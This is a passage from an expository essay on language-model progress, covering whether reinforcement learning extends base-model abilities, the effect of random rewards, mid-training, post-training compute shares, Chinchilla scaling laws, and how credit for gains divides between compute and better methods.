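The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, yet the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many real models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

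| Training steps | Problems used in training | New problems from the same collection | MATH500 (another test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

The model became much better at solving problems in one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all stayed level or fell. The fall came mainly with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's score on new problems rose 3 points with one attempt and fell more than 4 with 256. Five other training algorithms gave similar results. However, models trained with all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts, and the GRPO model fell below it only with further training. The decline that Yue and colleagues emphasise therefore doesn't appear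 on every test from the start.

They also compared which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had not, and failed on four that its starting model had solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues removed problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, then read its successful attempts at the hardest remaining problems. For five of these six problems, the model had produced at least one valid solution. Lucky guesses are even less likely to succeed in programming, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

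Learning from a stronger model had a different effect from reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the fine-tuned model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Good demonstrations can thus teach a model ways of reasoning that its own attempts would not have contained.

But pass@256 has little practical meaning without a way to pick the right answer out of 256. It can also understate how much reliability matters in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half of the time will finish about one task in a million, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises its success at each step to 95 percent, it will finish about 36 percent of the 20-step tasks. Training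 can therefore make long tasks feasible even when the base model could already do each step some of the time.

### Problems the base model never solves

Yue and colleagues used fairly short training runs. A run of 450 steps, with 1,024 attempts per step, has fewer than half a million attempts, under a tenth of DeepSeek's total. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the results at large k, and the researchers left open whether much more training would eventually make a model outperform its base model.

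Longer training in ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks that base models do badly on, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025). (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the earlier work.) The paper also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning taught a model to apply combinations of functions that its base model couldn't handle.

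The difference in tasks may explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Yue and colleagues. Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining text, while artificial tasks are rare or absent. Outsiders don't know exactly what data the Qwen models were pretrained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on data they controlled. These models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from a chain of clues. Pretraining covered only problems that took 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

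Reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty then gave different results:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.
- On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. This included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.
- Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably extend what the model could do.

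Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when the training problems are at the edge of its competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Problems that the model always or never solves have advantages of zero, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. As the model improves, it starts to solve some problems that were out of reach, and training can continue on those.

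Two studies support the practical lesson. *Frontier Learning* (2026) tested training at this edge on puzzles and decimal arithmetic. The training outperformed other methods, and neither longer answers nor extra computing time could fully explain the advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the problems during training, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

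In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much pretraining data from a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer its skills there. They wrote the same kinds of arithmetic problem as stories in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. Pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1 percent, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

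In this experiment, reinforcement learning could teach the models to combine short solutions into long ones, but it could not teach them the short solutions. The models were trained only on arithmetic stories, and the threshold for a model trained on the web is probably not 1 percent. Still, the experiment gives a single explanation for both sets of earlier results, which neither side had managed with models whose training data was unknown.

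Facts are presumably even harder to learn through reinforcement learning. A checker's verdict on whether an answer is correct carries at most one bit of information, so all 5.3 million such verdicts in DeepSeek's run would fit in a file of about 0.7 megabytes. That can be enough to select a better way of working, but it is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens a model learns from in pretraining.

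### Rewards that ignored the answer

An experiment with random rewards showed the importance of the base model even more clearly. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random instead of by a checker. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 when wrong answers were rewarded and 29.1 with true rewards.

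The trick often failed on models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Researchers who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited the method with gains that almost any reward would have produced.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 then has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities don't go above 1. Random rewards push the token's probability up as often as down, but clipping can cancel only the downward pushes, so the probability gradually rises. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

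One such habit in Qwen is reasoning by writing program code, without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. If answers with code are right more often, the score will rise even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test free of problems from the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the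 prompt format. Without the format, the model scored about as well before reinforcement learning as it did afterwards.

The other explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards, and that the drift from clipping is too small to matter. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards could also help a Llama model that hardly ever reasoned in code, though only on two kinds of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and warns that small differences in the prompt can substantially change Qwen's starting score.

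The cause is still unsettled, but the explanations all depend on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model could already do. In one experiment, the questions consisted of random tokens. A version of OLMo 2 responded very differently to this training depending on whether a short instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens.

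Contamination also affects the dispute about pass@k. Most of the base models Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics were from the Qwen2.5 family, and a model that has memorised a solution may well produce it once in 256 attempts. Their results for Llama and for recent programming problems make it unlikely that memorisation fully explains their findings.

### The stage in between

Mid-training may explain why Qwen responds so much better to reinforcement learning than Llama does. In this stage, the model still learns by next-token prediction, but on text that resembles the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues cite *OctoThinker* (2025), which gave Llama models mid-training on structured reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models did about as well as stronger Qwen models. This is good evidence that the difference between the families came largely from their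 training data.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models the same compute after pretraining and divided it differently between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Models did best on single attempts at problems of that difficulty when 20 percent of the compute went to reinforcement learning. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, 80 percent worked better. On these harder problems, combining both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent.

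Mid-training and reinforcement learning may not have to be separate stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared running one after the other with mixing mid-training data into reinforcement learning. Mixing gave the best results for the compute at almost every budget on kinds of logic puzzle that training had not covered. On familiar kinds, separate stages were competitive at medium budgets. If developers adopt mixing, it will be harder to say where pretraining ends, because the model would imitate text and learn from rewards in the same run.

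### How large is the effect?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the overall gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models without reasoning training, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

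Ho and Berg estimate that the reasoning models took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they started from. They attribute roughly half of the reasoning models' tenfold gain to extended thinking, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. An even split would mean that training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about three.

The gain also depends heavily on the subject. About 10 percent of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics and programming benefited most, probably because their answers are easy to check.

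The weakest part of this estimate was the assumption that each pair of models shared a base. Figures from December 2026 support it. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that companies should use pretraining loss to limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore shows whether two models differ in their pretraining. The table gives the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports from Kaplan's article, with Anthropic's own index of overall ability:

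| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

(Each company measures loss with its own code, so the losses of OpenAI's models aren't comparable with those of Anthropic's.)

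GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. GPT-4.5 is much better at predicting text but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) says OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5. In this comparison, the changes made after pretraining raised the index score more than a large improvement in pretraining did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The index can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer thinking it makes possible.

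SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. That may be slightly too simple, because Ho and Berg thought o3 could have started from GPT-4.1 instead.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index of AI abilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup only roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and much else changed in those years.

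### Does "pretraining, then light fine-tuning" still fit?

The phrase was accurate for InstructGPT, but the few figures available since then are much higher:

| Model or experiment | Compute after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% of pretraining |
| OpenAI's early reasoning models, as Ho and Berg estimate | up to 20% more training compute than the model they started from |
| The pipeline in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) | 17% of the total for reinforcement learning alone |
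| Small chess models, best division of compute | 20 to 28% of the total for reinforcement learning |
| Composer 1.5, from the coding company Cursor | more than pretraining |

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the most complete accounting of the compute used. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time. The 17 percent figure excludes the compute used beforehand to generate training data. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning went to generating the model's attempts, so its share should grow as models reason at greater length and carry out longer tasks.

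The chess result comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fitted a joint scaling law for the two stages to find the model size and division of compute that give the best play for a given total amount of compute. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for models with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for models with 680 million. If this continued at larger sizes, leading developers would have good reason to devote far more than 28 percent of their compute to reinforcement learning. But the trend may not apply to chatbots, because most of what people ask of them lacks the perfect checker that chess has.

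The figure for Composer 1.5 comes from Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article that also claims the same for leading laboratories in general. One company's coding model is poor evidence for that, because a specialised model can start from a modest base and be trained on a single kind of work, which makes a high share easier to reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable breakdown for their strongest models.

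The available evidence does suggest that those companies rely heavily on post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described modern post-training as many rounds of generating answers, scoring them and training on the results. Lambert compared its growing demand for resources to that of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach for most researchers.

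"Light fine-tuning" therefore no longer accurately describes how companies build leading models. Pretraining still supplies the knowledge and basic skills, and probably takes most of the compute in many of these models. But base models with the same pretraining loss can now become either a GPT-4o or an o3, depending on how developers train them afterward.

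## How much credit belongs to compute, and can the credit be divided?

Compute probably deserves the most credit for the improvement in language models, but no single split of the credit holds for every comparison. In the best-known estimate, bigger models and more training text account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement between 2012 and 2023, and better methods account for the rest. The split depends on the starting point, the test and the scale. Scale matters because some methods help far more when there is a lot of compute.

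### The case for compute

The classic argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

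Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. Adding knowledge works for the length of a typical project, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that uses much more of it does better.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton credits search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows. He doesn't argue that compute is enough by itself, and many methods, such as Google's 2007 table of word counts, don't keep improving with more of it. Language models also fit the lesson imperfectly, because they get most of their knowledge from human writing, and developers have gained a lot by choosing that writing carefully.

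*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, goes further and proposes that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Gwern's main evidence is GPT-3, which had an old design and a very simple training objective but could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-2, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, had much less of this ability.

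Gwern also suggests why scale might produce new abilities. A small network can memorise a table of sums in about the space it would need for a general method of addition, so learning the method has little advantage. Web text contains far too many sums to memorise, and a network that is large enough and trains for long enough eventually does better with the general method. This is plausible, but comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 can't test it. The explanation also depends on varied data, so it doesn't support crediting compute alone.

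### A formula for the loss

Scaling laws quantify the benefit of compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings (the lookup tables for tokens and positions). They found that ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The network's shape mattered so little that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, as in GPT-2.

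At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. The second term is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the additional loss from training on limited text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

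The formula gives these results for GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. The losses are predictions for DeepMind's training text, not measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
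| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher took 60 percent more compute to train than GPT-3, but the loss formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicts almost the same loss for both. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and by the same formula even an infinitely large model trained on that much data would have a loss of 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's. The benefit of more compute therefore depends on how developers divide it between model size and data.

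### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Developers built Gopher and GPT-3 this way because it seemed the best use of their compute. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that, for a given amount of compute C, the ideal model size grows as C^0.73 and the ideal amount of text only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

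Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and came to a different conclusion. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each.
- They fitted the formula above to all the results.

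The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold. The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from this work. By this rule, GPT-3 should have trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as it did.

Chinchilla was a test of how to divide compute between model size and training text. It used about as much training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher, and needed much less compute to run.

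Several details of the earlier experiments added up to a large error. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team set every run's learning-rate schedule for 130 billion tokens, which made models evaluated after fewer tokens look worse than they needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the difference to leaving out the embedding parameters, which make up a large part of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also points to the warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from zero, which took about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. A 50-million-parameter model needs only about a billion tokens under the later rule, so its training would have ended before the warm-up did.

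The Chinchilla paper had faults too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published fit of the formula was wrong and that a corrected fit agreed better with the other two methods. The table above uses the published values, so its second decimals aren't reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but the ratio stayed near 20 with any of the counts.

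Chinchilla makes the credit hard to divide. Its advantage over Gopher came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data, with no new architecture or objective. Researchers usually count this as a better method. By the published formula, a model with the right balance could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute, but a developer with very little compute would have gained much less from the same method.

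### Compute and methods from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates how much better methods contributed over a longer period. Anson Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models whose perplexity on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank was known. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters with an effective number that grows every year:

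N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ is the rate of progress. If α′ were 0.5, a model from 2020 would perform like a model from 2018 with 2.7 times as many parameters. The same kind of adjustment applies to the number of training tokens.

The best fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This adds up to a reduction of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a little under 60 percent of that increase came from using more compute.

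Ho and colleagues also asked how much each factor had lowered perplexity. This is harder to answer because the benefit of a better method depends on the size of the model. They used the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

### Dividing GPT-1's score

To calculate a Shapley value, one adds the ingredients one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the result improves when each ingredient arrives. An ingredient's share is its average improvement over all the orders:

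φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of ingredients added before ingredient i, and v is the score for a given set of ingredients. The shares always add up to the total gain.

In the GPT-1 ablations, for example, the pretrained transformer averaged 74.7, the transformer without pretraining 59.9, and the pretrained LSTM 69.1. The score for an LSTM without pretraining is missing, so the table uses two hypothetical values for it. Each cell gives the points credited to architecture, then the points credited to pretraining.

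| | If the missing score were 54.3 | If the missing score were 59.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture added first | 5.6, 14.8 | 0, 14.8 |
| Pretraining added first | 5.6, 14.8 | 5.6, 9.2 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 5.6, 14.8 | 2.8, 12.0 |

If the LSTM scored 54.3 without pretraining, the two ingredients would work independently, and the order in which they are added would not affect the credit each gets. If it scored 59.9, the transformer would be better than the LSTM only with pretraining. In that case, 5.6 points of the improvement would come only from combining the two ingredients, and the Shapley value would split those points equally between them.

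That equal split is only a convention. One could also credit all 5.6 points to the transformer, since an LSTM can't get them, or to pretraining, since a transformer can't get them without it. No experiment could settle this, because people who divide the credit differently would still agree on all four scores.

Pretraining adds 9.2 points more than architecture in both columns. This lead would be the same whatever the missing score was, because it equals the difference between the pretrained LSTM's score and that of the transformer without pretraining. But architecture's share of the total gain depends on the missing score, and would be 27 percent in the first column and 19 percent in the second.

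### The 60 to 95 percent

Ho and colleagues divided the credit among four ingredients: more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data. Four ingredients can be combined in 16 ways, and nobody had built most of the combinations, so the fitted formula had to supply their perplexities. These are some of the results:

| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better methods |
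|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

"Better methods" here includes better data, because a cleaner dataset and a network that learns more from the same text have the same effect in the formula. The formula also gives every model from the same date the same efficiency, so the 5 percent for GPT-2 may mostly reflect how soon it came out after the 2018 transformer. It doesn't measure the quality of OpenAI's methods.

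In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of all the gains from better methods in logarithms. (The figure of about 60 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the paper matches a comparison of translation systems that it quotes from earlier work.)

### When developers choose their own scale

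Developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort estimates based on historical data.

The rate of progress in the formula is the ratio of how much the loss falls each year to how much it falls when developers use more data. If better methods lower the loss by 5 percent a year and doubling the data lowers it by 2.7 percent, a year of progress is worth 3.6 times as much data. If doubling the data instead lowers the loss by 23 percent, the same year is worth only 1.15 times as much.

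The two percentages for doubling the data correspond to an exponent of 0.04, which Ho and colleagues estimated from the historical models, and one of about 0.37, from controlled experiments with Chinchilla's data. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the historical estimate may overstate progress by a factor of about nine.

The bias could also go the other way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the methods' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In one of Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

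The factor of nine is probably too large, because the two exponents measure different things. The preferred model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out the irreducible loss E, which lowers the fitted exponents. Kaplan and colleagues also left it out and found a data exponent of 0.095, only a little over twice 0.04. Even so, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

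Other estimates are no more precise. Ho's survey of the literature found error bars that together range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into one capability scale, reports direct estimates of between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on that scale at a fixed compute budget. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute to estimate a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, including post-training. These studies measure abilities on benchmarks, so their rates aren't directly comparable with a rate based on perplexity.

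### Dividing a 3,360-fold gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain by adding up particular innovations. Gundlach and colleagues extended their comparison of small LSTMs and transformers to the compute budgets of 2023 and combined it with other estimates. They arrived at a total of 3,360:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
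|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because gains in efficiency multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying the three numbers in the middle column gives a total gain of about 3,360, allowing for rounding. The base-10 logarithm of the transformer's gain, 352, is 2.55 and that of the total is 3.53, so the transformer's share is 2.55/3.53, or 72 percent.

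None of the three figures is a direct measurement at this scale. The 352 comes from extending two fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, from LSTMs trained with under 10¹⁷ operations to a budget of 1.3 × 10²². Gundlach and colleagues got the 3.7 by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is true and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Nobody knows how many developers followed that advice. Most of the 2.6 comes from an estimate in the literature that mixture-of-experts layers double efficiency.

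The earlier range for the total, 485 to 35,860, came from changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25 percent. It assumes that the curves match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that assumption, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The ranking is more stable than the total, since most of the credit goes to the transformer and the Chinchilla balance together in all these cases.

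A gap of a factor of 6.5 between the 3,360 and the 22,000 is still unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the gap. Both numbers are so uncertain that errors in either could also explain it.

### Why the parts don't multiply to the whole

The credit is also hard to divide because, at small scale, the gains from separate changes did not multiply. Multiplying the gains from each change between the LSTM and the modern transformer predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold.

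Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the refinements made after 2017, because ablating them separately overstated their effects. Gundlach and colleagues compare such ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform far worse than it did in the Model T. This test would exaggerate the progress made in engines, and similar tests would exaggerate the progress in brakes and gearboxes.

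Compute and methods can depend on each other even more strongly. Forecasters often treat capability as methods times compute, C = A × T, so that doubling either one always doubles the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods help here only while there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing until T also rises.

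Real models surely fall somewhere between the two formulas. But if they are anywhere near the second, removing either compute or methods would eliminate most of the progress. Ablating either one could then make it appear responsible for nearly all of that progress.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the past decade's improvements in methods may be only as useful as having about 20 times more compute. Moore's law, the rough rule that chips double in capacity every two years, gives a factor of 32 over ten years. Better chips may therefore have mattered more than better methods for a developer with very little compute.

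### Progress compared with what?

If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at that of 2018, and nobody improves the transformer in between. Someone who uses the LSTM as the reference will measure a tenfold improvement over those seven years, while someone who uses the 2018 transformer will measure none.

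Gundlach and colleagues calculated how quickly efficiency grows for mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it does not grow, because the models are always twice as efficient. Both calculations are correct. The first helps explain how far the field has come since LSTMs, but it could badly mislead someone trying to predict how much better next year's methods will be.

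It isn't clear how much of the eight-month halving time comes from this effect. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Ho's dataset contains many transformers from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistics should have shown no progress. However, compute increased so closely with publication date that the data can barely separate the two.

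The estimated rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to classify photographs halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy but every 0.7 months at 88 percent. The best models had only just reached 88 percent, and early methods could hardly have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

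### Why one study credits data and another the transformer

These results seem to conflict with those of Patel and Han, who found that better data saved more compute than better model recipes. They reported gains of 12.0 from data, 3.7 from recipes and about 15 from both. To compare these gains with the other results, we can use the Shapley value, which averages the logarithm of each gain over the two orders in which the improvements can be added. This credits data with a factor of about 7.0 and recipes with about 2.1. In logarithms, data's share of the combined gain is 72 percent, the same share that Gundlach and colleagues give to the transformer.

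The two studies can both be right because they measure different things:

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-2 | LSTM |
| Measure | Benchmark scores | Loss on web text |
| Training data | Varied | The same for every model |
| Scale | Measured at up to 10¹⁹ operations | Extended to about 10²² |

Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison misses the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, the switch to the transformer. Patel and Han also chose the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, which leaves out the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues used a single dataset in their experiments and left data improvements out of their total because they judged the published estimates, mostly gains of up to 3 times, too uncertain to include.

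Each study uses a measure that favors a different ingredient. Data that raises benchmark scores may barely reduce the loss on ordinary web pages, so a study that measures only that loss largely misses the improvement.

The two studies disagree mostly about what counts as progress. Their findings roughly agree where they overlap. Apart from the Chinchilla correction, both find that changes to the model and its training since the first transformers are worth a single-digit factor at the scales they tested.

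Multiplying the two results, to credit the transformer with a factor of 352 and data with another 12, would be wrong. The 352 refers to loss at a scale where nobody has trained an LSTM, and the 12 to fairly easy benchmarks at a thousandth of that compute. An experiment that trained LSTMs and transformers on both old and new data, and scored them all on the same benchmarks, would give a fairer comparison. It would have to be much larger than either study to show what happened in models like GPT-3.

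Ho thinks better data and the growing advantage of a few methods were both important, but neither fully explains the speed of progress. In Epoch AI's article, Ho points out that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more naturally than methods that need ever more compute.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

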